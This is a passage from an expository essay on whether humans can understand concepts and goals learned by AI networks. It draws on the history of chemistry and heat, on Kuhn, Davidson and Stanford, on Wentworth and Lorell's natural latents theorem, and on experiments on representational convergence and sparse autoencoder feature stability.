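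Priestley could produce, store and test the gas before anyone could correctly explain what it was. In the terms used for networks, he had designation without interpretation. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam built a theory of reference on cases like this. A speaker can name a substance using a sample, even while describing it falsely, and later scientists can find out what it is. McDowell recounts how critics turned this *causal theory* against Kuhn, arguing that if reference stays fixed while beliefs change, successive theories are about the same things and can be compared. Kuhn thought the theory was a great advance and accepted that it nearly works for "gold". But he pointed out that a sample of water does not determine whether steam is the same kind of thing, because someone still has to say what makes two samples the same.

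Lavoisier's chemistry also lost an explanation of why metals are so alike. Phlogiston theorists had held that all metals contain phlogiston. Kuhn notes that the new theory discouraged chemists from asking the question, which returned to science only in the twentieth century. The philosopher Hasok Chang cites losses of this kind in his defence of the old chemistry. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010) he credits Kitcher with the best version of the traditional verdict against phlogiston. Kitcher grants that the two theories fitted the facts about equally well at first, but argues that phlogiston theorists could not account for the evidence that emerged in the 1780s. Chang disagrees. According to Chemistry World's summary of his later book, he concludes that chemists rejected phlogiston too early and then in effect brought it back under other names. One candidate for this renamed phlogiston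 is the electrons that move freely through metals and give them their common properties.

According to Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, Chang concludes that science gains from maintaining several incommensurable "systems of practice" in the same field. *Scientific Rationality* (2017) is more cautious, arguing that the benefits Chang hopes for were unlikely, though keeping phlogiston and dropping it may both have been rational. In *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, Ladyman (2011) argues that phlogiston theory correctly described some of the causal structure of the world. Although phlogiston does not exist, the theory's supporters saw, for instance, that burning and rusting are the same kind of process and that smelting reverses it.

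### One concept where there should be two

Scientists sometimes have to split what had seemed to be a single concept. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argued that experimenters at the Accademia del Cimento, a scientific academy in seventeenth-century Florence, had one concept that covered both heat and temperature. Temperature is how hot something is. Heat here means the amount of energy that passes from one body to another. A bath of warm water can give off far more heat than a cup of boiling water, though its temperature is lower.

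The Florentines had thermometers. Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento* describes a 50-degree thermometer that read 13.5 degrees in melting ice and about 40 in the summer sun. According to Wiser and Carey, the Florentines used thermometers to register how strongly a source of heat or cold acted on a passive recipient. One well-known experiment fits this interpretation. Museo Galileo's *An experiment by the Accademia del Cimento* describes how the academicians set a thermometer at the focus of a curved mirror, in line with some ice, to find out whether mirrors reflect cold as they reflect the heat of embers. The experimenters were measuring a quantity fairly accurately about a century before anyone had a clear concept of it.

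In the middle of the eighteenth century, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black distinguished temperature from quantity of heat. One of his examples was mixing water at 100 degrees Fahrenheit with an equal volume of mercury at 150. If temperature and quantity of heat were the same thing, the mixture should settle halfway, at 125. It settles at about 120, so the mercury cools by 30 degrees while the water warms by only 20, even though the water gains the same amount of heat that the mercury loses. The difference is clearer in melting ice, which takes in enough heat to warm the same mass of water by about 80 degrees Celsius without its temperature rising. With only one concept for both, this is a contradiction, because heat enters the ice while its "degree of heat" stays the same.

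Neither "temperature" nor "quantity of heat" translates the Florentines' "heat", because the first makes sense of some of their statements and the second of others, much as with Priestley's gas. "Heat or temperature" doesn't work either, because they did not distinguish the two and then leave open which they meant. Carey also argued that children undergo the same kind of change, for example when they separate weight from density. She argued that learners can first take on a group of new words as placeholders, then gradually give them meaning through their relations to one another. Kuhn says something similar about "force" and "mass".

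### Could there be a language nobody could translate?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) denied that people can make sense of radically different concepts. He identified a conceptual scheme, or system of categories, with a set of languages that can be translated into each other. A wholly alien scheme would then be a language whose sentences are largely true but which nobody could translate into ours. Davidson argued that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation into one we know.

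Davidson's argument rests on how people interpret each other. We need to know what a speaker believes to learn what his words mean, and vice versa, so we can only begin by assuming that he is right about most things. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but in different arrangements.) If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, we can sensibly conclude that he uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch. Interpretation always depends on shared beliefs, and if we shared none with somebody, we would have no reason to think he was speaking at all. Davidson also noticed that Kuhn describes the world before a scientific revolution in post-revolutionary English, and he suggested that Kuhn's scientists might "be only words apart".

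Kuhn replied that learning a language is different from translating it. He agreed that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything another language can express. But that speaker has become bilingual, and may still be unable to translate what he has learned into his first language. When a historian adds Aristotle's terms to modern English, it is like adding "grue" and "bleen" to the usual colour words. The old and new terms carry conflicting expectations, so the added ones must be kept separate and used only for special purposes.

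In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn still spoke of translation, and warned that it often requires "sentences of great length and complexity". He asked readers to imagine Joseph Proust and Claude Berthollet, who disagreed about the composition of chemical compounds, conducting their dispute without the word "element". He later withdrew the claim that historians translate and spoke only of language learning. The earlier version is more useful for measuring how strange a goal is, because it allows old words to express a new concept, though at greater length.

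Other critics question Davidson's premises. Sankey argues in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* that two theories can be comparable even if they can't be translated into each other, since a historian can discuss the special vocabulary of both in ordinary language. Hernández Iglesias objects in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that denying the possibility of untranslatable languages conflicts with how languages evolve and how people learn them. A child learning to speak, for example, has no earlier language to translate into.

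Davidson's conclusion is weaker than it sounds. He accepted that one language may contain simple predicates that no predicate of another language matches, provided the two share enough for people to notice the gap. His conclusion therefore allows for many machine-only concepts. He also set aside, in a single remark, the possibility that translation might work in only one direction, which matters here. A modern writer can describe phlogiston in English using Lavoisier's vocabulary as well as most of Priestley's, but Priestley in 1770 would have had to describe oxygen without Lavoisier's. People trying to describe a machine-only concept likewise have to do so without the machine's vocabulary.

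### Theories that nobody had thought of

Someone has to think of a new idea before anyone can try to translate it. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford used scientists' failures to think of new ideas to argue against trusting our best theories. According to a review by Votsis, Stanford claims that scientists throughout history have failed to conceive of alternatives that the available evidence supported about as well as the theories of the day. Stanford drew his cases from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of a parent's body sends out particles that produce the same part in the child. He seems never to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because the same inherited material shaped them both.

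This is a problem because scientists often argue by elimination, ruling out all but one of the possible explanations and accepting the one that remains. The method is reliable only if they have considered every serious possibility. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who had raised this worry earlier: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Langosco and colleagues' formula for comparing goal hypotheses has the same weakness.

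Defenders of scientific knowledge have two main replies. Many point out that successful theories usually got something right that their successors kept, as Ladyman holds for phlogiston theory, so a rival nobody has thought of need not overturn everything. (The theory of natural latents addresses whether old concepts must survive inside new ones.) Ruhmkorff (2019), in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, argues that history does not show that theories in any particular field today have plausible rivals nobody has thought of, and that scientists in that field may in the long run gather evidence that there are none. They would still need that evidence before accepting a theory because they had ruled out its known rivals.

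Stanford's cases support the worry that a list of goal hypotheses may omit the true one, but not the further claim that the true one would be hard to state. The idea Darwin missed can be stated in one short sentence, using only words he knew.

### What carries over to a trained network

Schools now teach every concept mentioned here, so people can learn at least some concepts that the old vocabulary could not readily define. These examples don't show that people can learn all such concepts, because any that people never managed to learn would be missing from the record.

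It also suggests that people might come to know a goal even if, as the third step of the four-step argument supposes, no short human description comes close to it. Physicists learn "force" from examples and practice, and can then predict what will happen in new cases, though few of them could have learned it from a paragraph. An investigator might likewise learn to predict a network's choices from many examples without being able to put its goal into words. Tests that score written descriptions of a goal would miss this kind of understanding.

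The delays are less encouraging, and most of them came before anyone had the new idea. Black distinguished heat from temperature about a hundred years after the Florentine thermometers. Kuhn estimates that once Lavoisier's theory existed, few chemists took more than ten years to decide that it fitted the facts better than Priestley's, although Priestley himself never accepted it. Copernicus, however, made few converts for almost a century. Investigators who must decide whether to deploy a system will have much less time.

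In all these cases both sides were human. Kuhn relied on this when he argued that scientists from rival schools could learn to understand each other, because they have the same general neural apparatus and share their everyday world and most of their language. He added that a person who never feels at home in a new theory can still use it, because there are "natives" to depend on. A network trained on human writing shares some of this background, but one trained only on sensor readings from a chemical plant shares very little. Neither network's features have a native speaker who could correct a learner's mistakes, though learners can catch some of them by checking their understanding against the network's behaviour. Investigators also have an advantage Lavoisier lacked, because they can rerun a network as often as they like, read its internal states, and change one of them to see what follows.

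The most important difference is that combustion and heat have no goals. Chemists replaced "phlogiston" with "oxygen" because they wanted to explain and predict what substances do, and the new concept was useful throughout chemistry. A concept needed only to state the goal of one network might have no other use. We also learn little from this history about how aims depend on concepts, since smelters wanted metal from ore both before and after Lavoisier and could state that aim without either theory.

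## When are two minds guaranteed to share a concept?

A person and a network do not share the same kind of nervous system, as Kuhn's rival scientists do, but most networks learn from data about the world people live in. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the world favours certain concepts, so many different minds will end up using them. If that is true, many of the properties that can be stated briefly in a network's language should also be brief to state in a human one.

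### Three claims in one hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the hypothesis, and in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he divided it into three claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information about it that matters far away. For example, predicting when a sled will reach the bottom of a hill requires knowing its speed but not the motion of each molecule in its runners. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

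The argument for convergence is that distant things rarely affect each other in detail. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise soon swamps any effect the hairs could have on the mouse. It does need to track the cat's position and direction, as would nearly anything else that had to deal with the cat. Children's word learning is further evidence for convergence. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning among all the possible ones, so a baby must have found most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word.

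In a detailed 2023 critique, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner observed that the hypothesis also requires natural concepts to be well separated. One mind might track a gear's speed of rotation ω and its temperature T, while another tracked only a combined quantity such as ω²T. Small changes to the exponent would give endless further concepts, each slightly different. Wentworth thinks minds hardly ever use such in-between quantities, because the natural concepts form a roughly discrete set. If so, two minds would rarely divide the same system into different concepts, but Hewitt and colleagues expect this to be common.

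### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's paper includes a theorem about when one mind can be certain that another mind's variables contain its concept. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas, and agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the two parts with *latent variables*, which are quantities in the agent's model that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent variables may be completely different from Bob's because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine emphasised, models that make identical predictions can have very different internal structures.

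A variable Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

All the information that the two parts share then passes through Λ. For example, early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help to predict later ones, but they don't help someone who already knows the bias. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate, so each agent can fully explain the connection between the two parts.

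A variable is *redundant* if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone determines it too. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of its photograph, because any one patch is enough to tell the colour.

A *natural latent* is a variable that is both redundant and mediating. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Temperature is redundant because you can estimate it precisely from any fairly large region of the gas. It mediates because the molecules move chaotically, so once the temperature is known, the exact state of one region tells you almost nothing more about the exact state of a distant one. Both conditions hold to a very close approximation.

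### Why Bob's variables must contain Alice's

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose M is a mediator and R is redundant. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, since both are R. If R could be either red or green for some value of M, independence would mean that f₁(X₁) is sometimes red while f₂(X₂) is green, which is impossible. So each value of M allows only one value of R, which means R is a function of M.

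If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant. Bob's variables mediate because they fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice can therefore conclude, without knowing how Bob thinks, that her variable is a function of his. If Bob's variables are also a natural latent, the argument works in reverse, and each determines the other. Bob might describe the gas by the average energy of its molecules or by something no human has considered, but whatever he uses to explain why separate regions agree must determine the temperature.

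The same reasoning applies to successive scientific theories. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if scientists work with natural latents, they can be sure a later theory can express them, provided it makes the same predictions about the two parts and explains the connection between them. For instance, Florentine thermometer readings still make sense in a theory of molecular motion, which the academicians did not have.

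The condition is also necessary. Suppose Alice wants her variable to be a function of Bob's, whatever variables he uses. Bob might take X₁ itself as his explanation. The theorem permits this because X₁ trivially mediates. Someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from hearing it again. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob might equally have chosen X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂ alone. These two requirements together define redundancy, so only a natural latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's variables.

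This case also shows that Bob can satisfy the theorem without having a reusable concept of temperature. He could simply memorise the position and speed of every molecule in one region. That would be enough, because someone could calculate the temperature from what he had memorised. Wentworth and Lorell still expect most minds to form such a concept. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that can pass along little information has a reason to pass along only that variable. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

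### Two batches of coin flips

Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorem also has an approximate form. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which in effect records whether most flips were heads. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because the two batches may have different medians when the bias is close to one half. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit, so this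 rough check gives about the same average.

The theorem limits how uncertain the median can be to someone who knows the bias:

remaining uncertainty ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy. Here the limit is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds with room to spare.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier essay, defines "approximately determined" as having almost no remaining uncertainty of this kind, and leaves open whether that implies anything else. It does imply that guesses will usually be right, since the best guess about a quantity with 0.12 bits of uncertainty is wrong at most 6% of the time. But this error rate is an average over the situations the agents expect. If a mint started making only coins with a bias very close to one half, someone who knew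 the bias could often guess the median wrong. Similarly, "red" became a poor description of the robot's goal in the new warehouse.

No finite number of flips reveals the bias exactly, so the bias is not strictly redundant. A relaxed definition requires only that either batch give nearly as good an estimate as both together. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that whenever a variable is nearly natural in this relaxed sense, some other variable is nearly natural in the strict sense. They announced a proof in 2025, then reported in the online version of *Natural Latents* that it had a fatal flaw. In 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a proof that a computer could check. It shows that the total error grows by at most a constant factor, initially 1,771 and later reduced to 96. Even at 96, an error of 0.1 bits could grow to nearly 10 bits, more than the roughly 4 bits of information that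 Carol's two batches share. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would make the result much more useful.

### What Alice and Bob must already agree on

When people investigate an AI system's goal, the system is in Alice's position and they are in Bob's. They can be certain that their variables contain the goal only if it is a natural latent and they can explain the same connections in the world as the system does. With the roles reversed, the theorem guarantees that any natural human concept is a function of the system's variables. This helps people find human concepts inside a network, but it doesn't help them express a goal built from the network's own concepts in human terms.

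The theorem does not apply where the system predicts better than people. Suppose a forecasting network learns that soil moisture in one region predicts rain in another three weeks later, while meteorologists treat the two as unrelated. The network needs a variable to explain the connection and the meteorologists do not, so nothing in their thinking has to correspond to it. The theorem would apply once they had accepted and explained the connection. But machine-only concepts are most likely in areas where people do not yet predict as well as the system.

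Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner showed why with an example. Suppose two particles on a line are either both at +1 or both at −1. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so the side is a natural latent. A physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass is at +1 or −1, but the distance is always zero and reveals nothing about the side, so in this description the side is no longer a natural latent.

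Wentworth answered that physics favours one division, because causes act locally and variables that mix distant regions make little sense. One critic was not persuaded, since physicists often find it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass. Wentworth's argument seems stronger for a robot with a camera, which receives the world one patch at a time, than for a network that reads financial accounts or text, which have no close equivalent of physical space.

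A reader commenting on an earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, raises a related worry that the theory is circular because it starts from categories people already have, such as dogs, and works backwards. The reader argues that thermodynamics, by contrast, began with puzzling observations about heat and only later arrived at its concepts. The proof doesn't mention any human category, so the objection is to how researchers choose their examples. It would be stronger if they looked for natural latents only where they already had a word.

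### When there is no natural latent

Many connections between parts of the world have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the two parts are otherwise independent. Suppose X₁ is the toss of a fair coin and X₂ is a copy of the result that is wrong 10% of the time. If X₁ is used as the shared variable, someone who sees only X₂ still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If no variable is used, about 0.53 bits of the connection are left unexplained. Both errors are large, because each part holds only one bit.

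Two agents can then make identical predictions with different concepts. Alice may believe that X₂ is an unreliable copy of X₁, while Bob may believe that both are copies of a hidden original, each wrong about 5% of the time. Both expect X₁ and X₂ to match 90% of the time, but neither Alice's variable nor Bob's is a function of the other. Imperfect correlations like this are common, such as the one between height and weight, and the theorem guarantees very little about the variables that different minds use to explain them.

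Other researchers are working on such cases. *Condensation*, a 2025 essay, introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of concept formation, which has similar aims and methods. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), the theory also gives conditions under which two agents will and will not use the same latent variables. Outside those conditions, an agent's concepts may depend on details such as its prior beliefs and its design.

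### A function may be long to write out

Even where a natural latent exists, a function from one mind's variables to another's may be useless in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theory accounts for the information in a mind but not for how the mind stores it. Suppose Bob's variable is an encrypted version of Alice's. Each variable determines the other, so they are equivalent under the theorem, but nobody without the key could work out Alice's from Bob's in a reasonable time. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to cover how minds represent concepts, but the 2025 theorem still does not.

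A similar problem arises without encryption in the robot's world of sixteen kinds of object. Suppose colour, shape, size and texture are all natural latents, and the robot and its owner share all four. Every set of kinds is then a function of shared variables. But if the network had a single feature for six arbitrary kinds, the goal of collecting them would still have a strangeness of ten bits. The theorem limits which variables a concept can depend on, but puts no useful limit on the length of its description.

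Some of the 2023 criticisms now have less force. The main theorems then described what happens at infinite distance, but the speed of a gear matters only nearby. The 2025 theorem covers finite systems and quantifies the errors. The critics also found it worrying that three years of theory had produced no major experiment. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that trained networks tend to converge on similar internal representations, but those experiments were on networks in general and did not test for natural latents.

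### Would people understand an unfamiliar concept?

Wentworth allows that humans may lack some natural concepts. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing soon after moving somewhere cold. He likewise expects that if an AI system uses unfamiliar concepts, people will be able to use most of them, so few will be untranslatable. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess is that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis.

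Wentworth makes one exception, for systems with enough computing power to handle concepts too large for a human brain. His example is the set of DNA sequences typical of a tree species. This set is a summary that helps to predict every tree of that species, but nobody can hold all of it in mind. Biologists can still refer to the summary and reason about its properties without computing it. They designate the concept but only partly interpret it, and that might be the best people can do with a goal built on an equally large concept.

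### Do concepts depend on purposes?

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. It describes a board of 36 pixels, each black or white, and two programs that can flip them one at a time. The programs have the same view of the board and the same limit on their length. One earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and the other for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. A short program has to group the pixels, so the first would group them into top and bottom, and the second into rim and middle.

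This is a thought experiment, but the prediction is hard to doubt. The board starts in a random state, so initially no part of it carries information about any other part, and the programs have no informative natural latent to find. All the useful groupings come from the scoring. Human concepts may also depend on purposes. Ideas of justice, for instance, probably depend on human social instincts as well as on the world, so the hypothesis is more plausible for "tree" than for "justice".

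Wentworth replied that the hypothesis does apply across different purposes, and that a failure to converge across them is one of the main things that would refute it. But he limits this to agents with broad abilities, which need nearly all the natural concepts of their environment at one time or another, while narrower agents will use only some of them. Agents also don't need the same senses to share concepts, since humans use the concepts of infrared and radio waves though they can't perceive either. On this view, the pixel programs are too simple to count against the hypothesis. But a network that runs a chemical plant is also narrow, so the reply makes it less clear what the hypothesis predicts about such a network.

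Another reader of the essay suggested letting both programs play on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, and would learn the other's groupings to do so. Investigators have a similar reason to learn a system's concepts, even when those concepts serve no human purpose.

In the same exchange, however, Wentworth agreed that an agent might have a very unnatural goal, such as putting particular atoms in exact positions, and still plan with natural concepts, because they are by far the most efficient way to reason correctly about the world. The hypothesis could therefore be true of everything a system uses to understand its surroundings but false of its goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests trying to prove that an agent can succeed only at goals that can be stated in natural terms. Such a theorem would rule out many strange goals, at least for capable agents,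 but the essay does not offer a proof. The atom example also shows that an unnatural goal can be easy to describe, since a short list of positions could be enough to specify it.

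## Do trained networks converge on the same concepts, and on human ones?

The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which two minds must share a concept, but only experiments can show how often trained networks share one. Whether networks agree with each other is a separate question from whether they agree with people. Two networks that learned independently to run the same chemical plant might both track the same quantity, even if no engineer can say what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues draw the same distinction for language models. A representation may be common to many networks or peculiar to one, and people may or may not be able to interpret either kind.

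### Comparing two networks

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. To compare two networks, researchers treat each list as a point in space and ask which inputs lie close together in each network. Comparing the lists number by number would be pointless, because they may differ in length and numbers in the same position may be unrelated.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is a local measure. For each of n inputs, one finds the k closest other inputs in network A and the k closest in network B, and counts how many appear in both sets:

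overlap = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

With k = 10, a score of 0.2 means that on average two of the ten neighbours are the same. Unrelated networks score about k/(n − 1) by chance.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is a global measure. It tabulates the similarity of every pair of inputs in each network and scores how closely the two tables match, with 1 for a perfect match. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. All these measures can also compare a vision model with a language model if the experimenter gives the vision model a set of pictures and the language model their captions.

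### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and captions correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on them learn to represent the reality that produced them.

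Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more benchmark tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia, checking whether the captions a language model represented as most similar belonged to the pictures a vision model represented as most similar. Language models that predicted text better shared more of these neighbours with the vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, but this is well above chance, which is about 0.01 for the 1,024 pictures in the test. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

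They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world in which every event produces one picture and one caption, and either is enough to identify the event. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. At its optimum, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

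log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. These probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so both kinds of network end up with the same similarities. Colours provide a rough check. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and again by how language models represent their names, and both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colour.

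Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture can convey a belief in freedom of speech. Like Wentworth, they limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a system built for a narrow task may do better with shortcuts. Another caveat is that developers often want AI to reason as people do, which could push their systems towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

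### The Aristotelian reanalysis

Larger networks can score higher on some of these measures without being any more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to width and depth. For two unrelated networks, the CKA score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width, or number of values in a representation. This ratio reached 8 in the data they re-examined. Width does not affect the neighbour overlap expected by chance. Depth matters because nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so experimenters compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks therefore have more chances to match by luck.

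To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, recomputed the best score, and repeated this many times. The shuffled scores give a threshold τ that unrelated networks would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is then

max[ (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ].

For example, an observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

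They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, because networks that matched in every distance would also have the same neighbours.

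The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best score over all layers can itself eliminate a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared only the middle layers, or only the last ones, the trend with language-model size kept its direction after calibration. Global convergence is therefore still an open question, but agreement about neighbours has held up in every reanalysis so far, at least for small sets of pictures.

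*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that networks agree about which items are related even beyond local neighbourhoods. For each network, the researchers linked all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length, and the trees also overlapped more as models grew. But Shi and colleagues report that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the local result.

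A test of distances by You and colleagues is more informative. They gave shared neighbours less credit the more their distances differed between the two networks. When a 10% difference cut the credit to 39%, the average score fell to 39% of its original value. With a rule ten times stricter, it fell to 6%. These figures suggest that distances in the two networks are similar but not the same, typically differing by something like 10 to 20%.

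### How near is a near neighbour?

Among only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a picture of a car. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both match it with the only other car. In a large one, they find different but reasonable matches. The vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

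When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to scale, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues agree that a larger collection makes the test finer, and overlap remained stable when they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on ten neighbours in the larger collections. Networks trained on the same kind of data can therefore match in fine detail, while those trained on different kinds match mostly in broad categories.

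Missing information explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote much longer captions for pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that length, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as two vision models did on CKA, which mostly reflects broad structure, but only 51–58% as much on RSA, which ranks every pair of pictures by similarity. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, the RSA figure rose to 77–85%, so the disagreement is not confined to fine detail inside categories.

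All these scores average over everything a network represents, so a network with one very unusual feature among thousands could score almost as well as one without it. The network's goal might still depend on that feature. Researchers have to compare features one by one to find out whether unusual ones are shared.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for listing a network's features. Their training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and the same data, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two were similar enough in both the direction that detects the feature and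 the direction that writes it back. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model whose autoencoders had four times as many features. When they compared nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret.

The network stayed the same throughout this experiment, so the disagreement came from the autoencoders. The amount of overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more with an older design that penalises activity instead of allowing a fixed number of active features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports a consistency score of about 0.80 for the fixed-number design with a suitable architecture and training setup. Barez and colleagues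 still conclude that often fewer than half of features persist from seed to seed, though broader clusters of related features may be more consistent.

The largest test of this kind explains much of the pattern. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the network's predictions. Many of them responded to word fragments or punctuation, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

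The unstable features also occupied nearly the same region of the network's internal space in every run, even though the individual features differed. Two surveyors can likewise map the same field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other measuring along and across a slope. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, in which they placed 80 features in general positions and confined another 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Confining features to so few dimensions is therefore enough to make them unstable, but the experiment doesn't show that this explains every unstable feature in a real network.

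Stable features seem to reflect what a network has learned, because most of the stability disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically generated explanations of the random network's features could still score well, so a plausible label is not good evidence that a feature is real.

A goal's measured strangeness also depends on the seed, and could be high with one seed's dictionary and low with another's. Investigators could reduce this problem by using only features that reappear across many seeds, but they might then miss a rare feature that matters.

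None of these experiments compares the features of different networks. Huh and colleagues cite a study that does. In it, Dravid and colleagues found single neurons that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Some features are therefore common to many networks, but we can't tell from this what proportion are.

### Do networks agree with people?

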